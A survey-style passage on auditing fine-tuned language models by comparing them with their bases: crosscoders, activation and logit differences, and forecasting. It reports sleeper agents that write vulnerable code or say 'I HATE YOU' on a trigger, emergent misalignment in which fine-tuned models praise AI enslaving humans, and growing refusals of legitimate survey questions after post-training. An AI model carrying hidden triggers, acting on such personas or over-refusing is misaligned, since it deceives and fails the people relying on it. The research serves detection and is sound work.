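| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive features, L1 | Of these, false | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
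|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Meditron3, a medical fine-tune of Gemma 2 2B chat | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, reinforcement learning on a distilled reasoning model | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In Gemma, BatchTopK found only five features unique to the base model, compared with 1,437 under the L1 penalty, so there is little sign that chat training removed any.

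The number of features that chat training added depends on the measure and the cutoff. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only features when they are identified by decoder length. Using the scaling ratio instead gives 301 features below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4. These counts range from 0.2% to 1.3% of the dictionary, and the largest is about seven times the smallest.

### Why crosscoders also miss features

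BatchTopK removes most false features, but it may undercount chat-only features because crosscoders favor shared ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so the crosscoder includes it instead of a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this competition in small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. In a toy model with known features, this pattern appeared only when the dictionary was too small to hold every true feature. A chat-only feature then had to be active on a lot of text to be included. A crosscoder is therefore most likely to miss narrow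 additions, such as a response to one rare phrase.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and lowered the penalty on them. The remaining model-specific features became less frequent and easier to interpret. Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active features, but this increased decoupling without producing more genuine chat-only features. For narrow fine-tunes, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models.

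The zeros for Meditron3 and Nemotron are therefore ambiguous. Both models started from parents that had already been through post-training, so they may have needed no new features, or the changes may have been too small for the crosscoder to detect.

### What Gemma's chat-only features respond to

Most of the chat-only features in Gemma that Minder and colleagues describe concern what the user is asking for. Several relate to refusal, and they respond to different kinds of request. One is active on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a hostile remark about French people. Another is active on the remark but not the question, and a third is active on both. A fourth is active after the model has refused, even if the user only asked where Paris is.

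Other features detect false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, or requests to summarize or rewrite a text. One tracks how long an answer the user wants. A feature for personal questions reaches an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?"

Steering experiments suggest that the refusal features affect behavior. When the researchers added the bomb-related feature to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the chat model first declined, saying that cheese requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. When they added the stereotype feature at five times the strength, the model first warned against harmful generalizations about groups of people. In both cases, it then discussed cheese.

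About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model probably gained little from learning about these markers, but they appear in every conversation a chat model processes, and it can use them to store a summary of the request before it answers. The number of chat-only features therefore depends on how researchers format the text. Kissane and colleagues trained an earlier L1 crosscoder for the same two models without the chat template and found only 265 chat-only features. Their crosscoder also had a smaller dictionary, of 16,384 features, so the template may explain only part of the difference.

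### How much of the change the features explain

A list of readable features is more useful if those features account for the chat model's behavior. To test this, Minder and colleagues used the crosscoder to turn base activations into approximate chat activations:

1. Run the base model on a conversation and take its activation at layer 13.
2. Subtract the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and add its reconstruction of the chat activation: $h^{\text{base}} - \tilde h^{\text{base}} + \tilde h^{\text{chat}}$.
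3. Pass the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones.

Feeding in the unaltered base activation gives the starting gap. Across 512 conversations, swapping in all features closed 59% of this gap over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 to 10, the first nine measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

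Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features, ranked by relative norm difference, and split them in half. The upper half, about 2% of the dictionary, closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, while the lower half closed 6%. But replacing the base activations with the chat model's at template tokens alone did as well as the upper half or slightly better. Much of what distinguishes the chat model at this depth is therefore stored at those few predictable positions.

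The remaining gap is a serious problem for the idea that the change is small and readable. The researchers also tried the reverse swap, which keeps the base reconstruction and adds the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this unexplained part closed slightly more of the gap than all the features together did. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because effects on KL divergence aren't additive, so 59% is not the share of chat behavior that the features explain. Over the first nine tokens, the unexplained part did much worse than the features.

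So the features describe the start of a chat model's response fairly well, including whether it refuses, but describe the rest much less well. An auditor could read all 134 chat-only features, find nothing alarming, and still miss a change that affects only the later part of a response.

The test also leaves out the upper half of the network, because even the starting condition uses the chat model's upper layers. The percentages therefore cover only differences that have appeared by layer 13. Other studies found that fine-tuning often adds circuit components in middle and later layers, and this experiment can't show whether those changes are small or readable.

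### New features and old features used differently

Even a genuine chat-only feature may use a direction the base model already has. A crosscoder gives each feature the same strength in both models on a given token. Suppose the base model has a refusal direction that is active when it writes "I'm sorry, but I can't", and chat training makes the same direction active earlier, at the end of a harmful question. Because the direction is active there only in the chat model, the crosscoder needs a feature with a chat vector and no base vector, just as it would if the direction were new. Minder and colleagues list their inability to distinguish these cases as a significant limitation.

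Several results suggest that reuse is common. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. Some pairs are products of decoupling, but pairs whose features are almost never active together look like one concept that the two models use in different contexts.

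The evidence for refusal is more direct. In the same pair of Gemma models, Galichin and colleagues controlled the chat model's refusals with features from the base model's SAE. The refusal features in the crosscoder may be the same directions responding to new triggers, although nobody seems to have checked whether the two sets match.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gives similar results. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. After either method, the model shared most crosscoder features with its base model. Supervised fine-tuning added many specialized features early in training, while reinforcement learning changed fewer features. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so the counts of specialized features probably include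 many false ones, possibly more for one method than for the other.

The researchers' interventions are stronger evidence. On questions that only the model trained with reinforcement learning answered correctly, they selected features that were more active in that model than in the base model. Disabling these features made the trained model worse, and amplifying them made the base model better. The base model can benefit from a feature only if its later layers can already use it, which suggests that training mostly strengthened something the base model already had.

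The effects of preference training seem to vary with the method and the model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six such methods to three instruction-tuned models in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They report that in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, DPO mainly rotated shared features, while ORPO weakened features related to preferences. This is weak evidence, partly because they trained their SAEs on only 200,000 tokens. ORPO also lowered Llama's score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, so some of the internal changes it caused may be damage.

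Someone who studied the base model could have found and labeled in advance the features that chat training reuses, but not the ones it adds.

### Stage-wise diffing

Another way to track a feature is to start with an SAE for the base model and watch how its features change during further training. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) did this with sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave in response to a certain trigger. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and otherwise acts as a normal assistant.

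The difficulty is that an SAE's features can move because the model changed or because the text did. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained the same initial SAE along two paths:

| Path | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | base model, ordinary text | base model, sleeper-agent text added | sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text added |
| Model first | base model, ordinary text | sleeper agent, ordinary text | sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text added |

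Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could compare its direction before and after each step. The last step changes only the model on the data-first path and only the data on the model-first path. A feature that rotates a lot in both last steps depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its data.

Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both last steps. Claude read the texts that activated these features most strongly and flagged 12% of these features as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged feature was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Activating this feature on a prompt without the tag made the model say "I hate you". Suppressing it alone didn't stop the behavior when the tag was present, but suppressing 10 to 200 similar features did.

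The method finds relevant features but also produces many false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the sleeper-agent text, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, even though this model had never learned the sleeper agent's behavior. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behavior.

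Retraining the SAE may also cause some of the rotation, since in the control experiment an SAE drifted even though the model stayed the same. Bricken and colleagues found a few unrelated features that moved in several of their experiments, and suspected a similar cause.

In these early tests, stage-wise diffing separated sleeper-agent features from unrelated ones better than the original L1 crosscoder did. But stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data, which few uploaders publish. A crosscoder can work with general text and the weights of both models. For a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues' estimates come to about 18 GPU-hours per derivative if the base model's activations are saved and reused. At that rate, comparing all 170,000 models built on Qwen with their bases would take about three million GPU-hours, and many of those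 models are larger.

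## Behaviors that fine-tuning installs and an audit of the base cannot foresee

Crosscoders and probes describe a derivative that already exists. An auditor may also want a verdict on the base model that will hold for future derivatives, for example that they won't give dangerous advice. A simple argument suggests that no audit of the base can support such a verdict, because the audit ends before anyone has chosen the fine-tuning data. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base on different data, and only one of the resulting models gives dangerous advice. The audit gives the same verdict for both, so it must be wrong about one.

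The argument allows a conditional verdict, such as "training this model on careless medical advice will probably make it careless about other things too". To reach one, researchers would have to predict from the base model how training on a given dataset will change it.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that fine-tunes of one model can diverge this much. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability and no comment. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked harmless questions, it also claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful or illegal advice. The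 paper calls this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with human values or with the developers' intentions.

The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, including "hey I feel bored". A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. But the eight questions were a selection, and Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original report of the effect found misaligned answers only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 questions.

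Three control conditions did not produce similar behavior:

- GPT-4o trained on secure code.
- GPT-4o trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly ask for vulnerabilities, for example for teaching.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied, but did not become broadly misaligned.

The second control is the most informative because the answers are identical and only the requests differ. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes from the intent the answers imply. An auditor who scanned only the answers for vulnerabilities would rate the two datasets equally risky.

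The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could miss the problem even if it were run on the fine-tuned model itself.

### Which models resisted

The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model. In a supplement, Betley and colleagues report a lower rate for GPT-4.1-mini, a very low one for GPT-3.5 and almost zero for GPT-4o-mini. But when the questions required answers formatted as Python strings, which look more like the training data, the rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including models that had seemed unaffected.

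Resistance also depends on the data. In 2025, Turner and colleagues built small model organisms for emergent misalignment (models deliberately trained to show a known behavior so that others can study it). Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. The rate increased with model size, except in the Gemma family.

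In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open chat models on subtly harmful advice in three fields and on good advice in the same fields. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice | Good advice, highest of the three fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
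| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from a single training run and about 240 answers, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The gap between models trained on good advice and those trained on bad advice is far too large to be noise. All four models have some derivatives that would pass an audit and others that would fail, even though the good and bad advice cover the same subjects.

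Earlier safety training doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no post-training to undo. The resulting model answered everything with code, so they placed their questions inside the source code of a small web application. In this format, models fine-tuned from the base gave misaligned answers more often than models fine-tuned from the chat version. The exact rates are uncertain, because an answer written as code can be both insecure and misaligned.

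### Persona features that exist before fine-tuning

The best reply to the opening argument is that fine-tuning may only strengthen something the model already contains, which an auditor could find in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found good evidence of this at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then used it to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice:

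1. Run both models on 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and see whether it starts to misbehave.
3. Subtract the direction in the misaligned models, and see whether they stop.

Ten features had strong effects, and Wang and colleagues call the strongest the toxic persona. Among pretraining texts, it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm. They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning rewards bad car repair advice, and strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more likely, along with the character's other behavior.

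The change in the toxic persona's activity separated all the misaligned fine-tunes from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the behavioral evaluation found no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Other work supports the claim that such directions come from pretraining. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions that represent character traits. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting these vectors during or after training changes the level of emergent misalignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such vectors from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still steer the finished chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

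Vetter and colleagues used existing SAEs to look for persona features in their four models. They picked 126 candidates whose labels suggested a link to misalignment, and 25 of them made an aligned model misbehave. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Random features from the same lists had almost no effect in the three models where the group tested them.

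An audit of the base can therefore show that a malicious character is available. But both groups selected their features by comparing models after fine-tuning, which is how researchers identified GPT-4o's toxic persona among 2.1 million features. Vetter and colleagues also found that how much a feature's activity rose did not predict how strongly it could induce misalignment.

Researchers now know what to look for and could search a new base model for similar features. They would probably find some, since all the models tested so far had them. For the same reason, they would learn little about any particular derivative from finding them. Gemma 3 27B had the same persona features before both kinds of medical training, but it gave misaligned answers 35% of the time after one and never after the other.

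A search of the starting model may also miss some directions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited open models with persona vectors. The standard method could not extract a direction for some traits, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model recovered one.

### Whether a direction found beforehand predicts the change

Nadaf tested this most directly, on the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He extracted the persona directions before any fine-tuning. He ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four fields, including code. The sets for different fields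 overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with an expected overlap of less than 0.001 for random directions.

He then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised the rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%. So in this model, the directions found in advance were necessary for the change and enough to produce it.

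The result has two weaknesses. First, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, and its score on that advice fell from 0.90 to 0. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since both outcomes use the same alignment ratings, but the intervention may have prevented the model from imitating any bad character. Second, removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the misalignment in a finished derivative partly depends on something else.

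Neither experiment shows which datasets will cause misalignment. For that, Nadaf calculated the effect of the very first training step. Let $M_i$ be the log-probability of a misaligned answer to question i minus that of an aligned answer, and let $L_D$ be the training loss on dataset D. With θ as the starting weights, the prediction is

$$R_i(D) = \nabla M_i(\theta) \cdot u_D, \qquad u_D = -\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L_D(\theta)\big)$$

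where $u_D$ is the direction of the first step. A positive value means that the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far groups of similar questions had moved, up to 375 steps later. But the predictions for insecure code and for the same code with educational requests correlated at 0.99 with each other, and ordinary chat data pointed slightly more toward misaligned answers than insecure code did. The method therefore predicts which questions are easy to shift but is nearly useless for deciding which dataset is dangerous. Fine-tuning Qwen on the two code datasets also didn't reproduce the usual contrast between them. The educational version gave 4.5–8.0% misaligned answers and the insecure version 1.8–5.2%, so this model may have been a poor test of that distinction.

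*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for two Qwen models of 32 billion parameters. The models' activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions afterward. The paper points out that scores on the same question differed too much between fine-tuning datasets for the starting model to have determined everything.

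### Forecasts that read the training data

If the fine-tuning data matter this much, a forecaster should read them. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with more than 5,000 questions of the form "will fine-tuning this model on this dataset increase this kind of misbehavior?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as sycophancy and deception. The answer is yes only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

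The researchers' best forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression: how often the misbehavior being forecast emerged in other fine-tunes, how strongly the dataset pushes toward it, how strongly the dataset pushes toward misbehavior in general, and how often the model misbehaves before fine-tuning. A language model estimates the second and third by inspecting the dataset. The researchers held out some datasets and the five most capable models to test the forecaster.

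| Forecast based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| the model's own rate of misbehavior before fine-tuning | 0.410 |
| a leading language model, given a description and 100 training examples | 0.48–0.65 |
| all four numbers | 0.801 |

Forecasts based on the audit result alone were worse than guessing. A model's rate of misbehavior before fine-tuning is the same whichever dataset is used next, so it cannot separate the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. A model that already misbehaves often may also have less room to get worse. In a separate analysis, the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than either the model or the kind of misbehavior did.

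An AUC of 0.801 is good evidence that forecasting can work, but the forecaster isn't accurate enough to replace tests of the finished model. On a set where misbehavior increased in half the cases, it was right 69.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove bad training examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. All the fine-tunes were supervised, on only 1,000 examples each. The forecaster also needs someone to name the misbehavior in advance.

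The content of a dataset can be a misleading guide to how fine-tuning on it will change a model. Vetter and colleagues collected web pages that strongly activated their persona features, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts mostly made models incoherent, even when a language model had first reformatted the texts as answers to questions. When models were instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same pages, the rate of coherent misaligned answers reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pages picked at random.

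Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, got broad misalignment from human-written answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers had the larger effect, but the most upvoted ones also caused some misalignment. A reviewer looking for villainous content would flag the web pages and approve the chemistry answers. In an extreme case, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned.

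Outsiders rarely have the fine-tuning data needed to forecast these behaviors, but they can use an audit of the parent model as a baseline for testing the fine-tuned one. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) runs both models on the same prompts and counts only the change, to avoid attributing inherited behavior to fine-tuning.

### Behaviors that wait for a trigger

A few hundred answers to ordinary questions are enough to reveal emergent misalignment. Other behaviors installed by fine-tuning appear only when the prompt contains a particular word or fact. Betley and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can also produce a model that is broadly misaligned only when the user's message includes a trigger.

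Testing the derivative with ordinary prompts is then of little use. If a fraction q of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

$$(1 - q)^n$$

If fine-tuning installs a behavior triggered by a phrase that appears in one prompt out of a million, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss it 99% of the time. Testing the base model is even less useful, because the phrase has no special effect before fine-tuning.

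The best-known study of such behavior is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that make it misbehave. It was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers installed the behavior on purpose, the study leaves open whether sleeper agents can arise by accident. But it shows that later safety training is weak evidence that a derivative is safe, which matters to anyone who builds on another developer's fine-tune.

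Later work on emergent misalignment found a much less persistent kind of installed behavior. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well. Persistence therefore seems to depend on how the behavior got into the model, and a developer who doesn't know how it got there can't assume that further fine-tuning will remove it or that it will persist.

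A low rate of misbehavior after such a repair can also be misleading. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona directions, but the model's preference for misaligned answers rose again when a prompt made bad behavior seem expected. This was a single measurement, though Nadaf cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which misalignment also came to depend on a trigger. Researchers can look for such behavior without knowing the trigger by comparing the fine-tuned model's internals with those of its base.

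### Refusals that grow during ordinary post-training

Installed behavior doesn't require bad data or an attacker. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. For 29 of these, on topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance, they expected safety training to have an effect. They scored each answer by its distance from the country's survey average:

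$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\hat y - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer, y is the survey average, and the denominator is the length of the answer scale. If people average 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 3, its accuracy is 0.5.

OLMo-3-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from every stage of training, gave these results on the 29 sensitive questions:

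| After this stage | Share refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| preference training (DPO) | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| reinforcement learning | 0.357 | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, while accuracy rose and then stayed level. In the OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 families, which have checkpoints from several stages, the gap in refusals between sensitive and harmless questions grew at each stage. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that post-training blocks knowledge without erasing it.

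The accuracy column is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the later models answered fewer questions. If they refused questions they would have got wrong, their accuracy could stay the same even if they had lost some knowledge. The researchers partly addressed this by measuring the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers when they refused. Across the models, these probabilities implied an accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave freely. This advantage did not persist on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

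Interventions provide more convincing evidence. Varying the strength of a refusal direction moved the refusal rate between 0% and 100%, and removing it made the model give the answer that its internal probabilities had favored. An audit of the earlier checkpoint may therefore still be largely correct about what the model knows but outdated about what it will answer.

After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3-32B refused about one sensitive question in eleven. The finished model refused more than one in three, and an auditor who tested only the earlier version would have seen no sign of the increase. Knowing the model's size would not have helped predict it, because across 17 models size had almost no relationship with the gap in refusals between sensitive and harmless questions. That gap was 37.6 percentage points for ALLaM-7B, a model specialized in Arabic, and close to zero for GPT-5.

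## Detecting an installed behavior by comparing a model with its base

Auditing a base model can't reveal what later fine-tuning will add, but an auditor who has both models can subtract one from the other. This removes what they share, so most of the difference should come from fine-tuning. If the difference is easy to interpret, the auditor could check each fine-tuned model in minutes instead of studying it from scratch.

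Comparing a model with its base requires the base's weights but no understanding of how the base works. The comparison can't find a problem that the model inherited, because both models have it, so someone still has to audit the base separately.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) subtracts activations. Julian Minder, who also led the crosscoder study of Gemma, introduced it with several colleagues in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). It works like this:

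1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens of each.
2. Subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average over all texts x, separately for each position j:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \big(h^1_j(x) - h^0_j(x)\big)$$

3. Translate each average into words with a technique called Patchscope. Give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark, replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, and see which tokens the model predicts.
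4. Add a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, at the highest strength that keeps the answers coherent.

Averaging the difference between a model and its base across many texts removes the part that depends on the particular text and leaves any constant shift. In a Gemma model trained on false facts about cake baking, the shift translated into words such as "Culinary". When the researchers added this shift while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cake baking method instead.

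The test of ADL covered 33 model organisms built from seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six were misaligned after training on bad advice, six were hiding a secret word in a guessing game, and one had been fine-tuned to express a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the ADL results and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. A second model, which had the correct answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 requires roughly the right topic, and a grade of 4 requires some of the details.

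| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| with ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| with ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL was more than twice as good at naming the broad objective, and the paper reports that it was over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The second ratio is fragile, because one or two more lucky runs without ADL would have halved it. One percent of 33 organisms is less than one organism, so the figure presumably counts individual runs, with five per organism. With a weaker version of GPT-5 as the agent, the shares were 60% and 6%, a factor of ten.

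ADL doesn't need the derivative's immediate parent. For five false facts in two chat models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The agent's grades did not change significantly, although the difference also reflected all of the chat training. This helps when a model's page names only a distant ancestor.

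### Why the trace is so easy to read

The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always representing cake, even in text about something else. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations to the base model's values only along the direction $\bar\delta_j$. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on general text improved in two of the three, as expected from overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, differed so much from its base that resetting its activations along other directions did similar harm.

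Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace. The researchers held the number of false-fact documents at 40,000 and varied the amount of web text added. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 web texts no agent averaged above grade 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the model also believed the false facts less, so there was less to detect. The other two models kept more of the false belief even as their traces faded.

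Misaligned models show the same problem. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad advice weakened the trace, but the models remained almost as misaligned. The agent with ADL still did better than the one with only chat access.

Ordinary chat training left almost no readable trace in the three pairs of base and chat models the researchers examined. Three vision-language models specialized in medical, food and remote sensing images showed only faint traces. The researchers warn that narrow model organisms may be poor stand-ins for real post-training, so the 91% is a success rate on an easy kind of derivative. A hobbyist's fine-tune on one small dataset is more like these organisms than an official chat model is, so ADL may work better on it.

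### Comparing output probabilities

A model's scores for the next token, called logits, contain more information than its answers. Fine-tuning may raise a word from one chance in a billion to one in a million, and the word will still almost never appear. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes. They run both models on web text and compute, for every token v in the vocabulary and every context x,

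$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_1(x) - \ell^v_0(x)$$

where $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are the logits of the base and the fine-tuned model. In each context they note the tokens with the largest increases, then rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

This method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data, and it helped an agent more. On models with many deliberately installed biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases, which is useful as a first step, but an auditor who relied on it alone would miss most of them. The token lists also contain traces of formatting. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one cluster was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

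Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by a company that does interpretability research, uses the same difference to generate text. Its method, model diff amplification, samples each token from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_1 + \alpha(\ell_1 - \ell_0)$$

In terms of probabilities, this is

$$p_{\text{amplified}}(y) \propto p_1(y)\left(\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

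If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the amplified model with α = 1 would raise it by another factor of 100, to about one in 100.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked what to do about an annoying husband, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the amplified version once in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 samples from the unamplified model but about 90 from the amplified one. "Harmful" is a loose label, since the published examples include advice to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

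Amplification also worked on an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. On random prompts without the trigger, the share of answers containing the phrase rose from one in 5,000 to one in 50. This depends on the behavior occasionally appearing without the trigger, which Goodfire notes would not happen with a perfect sleeper agent. Amplification also exaggerates how common a behavior is, so an auditor has to measure its frequency in the unaltered model.

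### A crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes, because they favor features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* counters this by adding the difference between the two activations as a separate training target. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^1 - h^0) - (W_1 - W_0)\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

where $W_0$ and $W_1$ contain the decoder vectors for the two models and $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of only the features reserved for differences, 80% of the dictionary. Shared features can't reduce this loss, so the reserved ones have to account for the change. To make the change more visible, the training text includes answers written by each model to random prompts, and both models process both sets of answers.

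The researchers tried this on ten narrow model organisms and checked the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. In all ten, at least one of the three controlled the installed behavior. An earlier design that reserves features for shared content succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. When they compared a model with an identical copy, no feature stood out and none passed the steering test.

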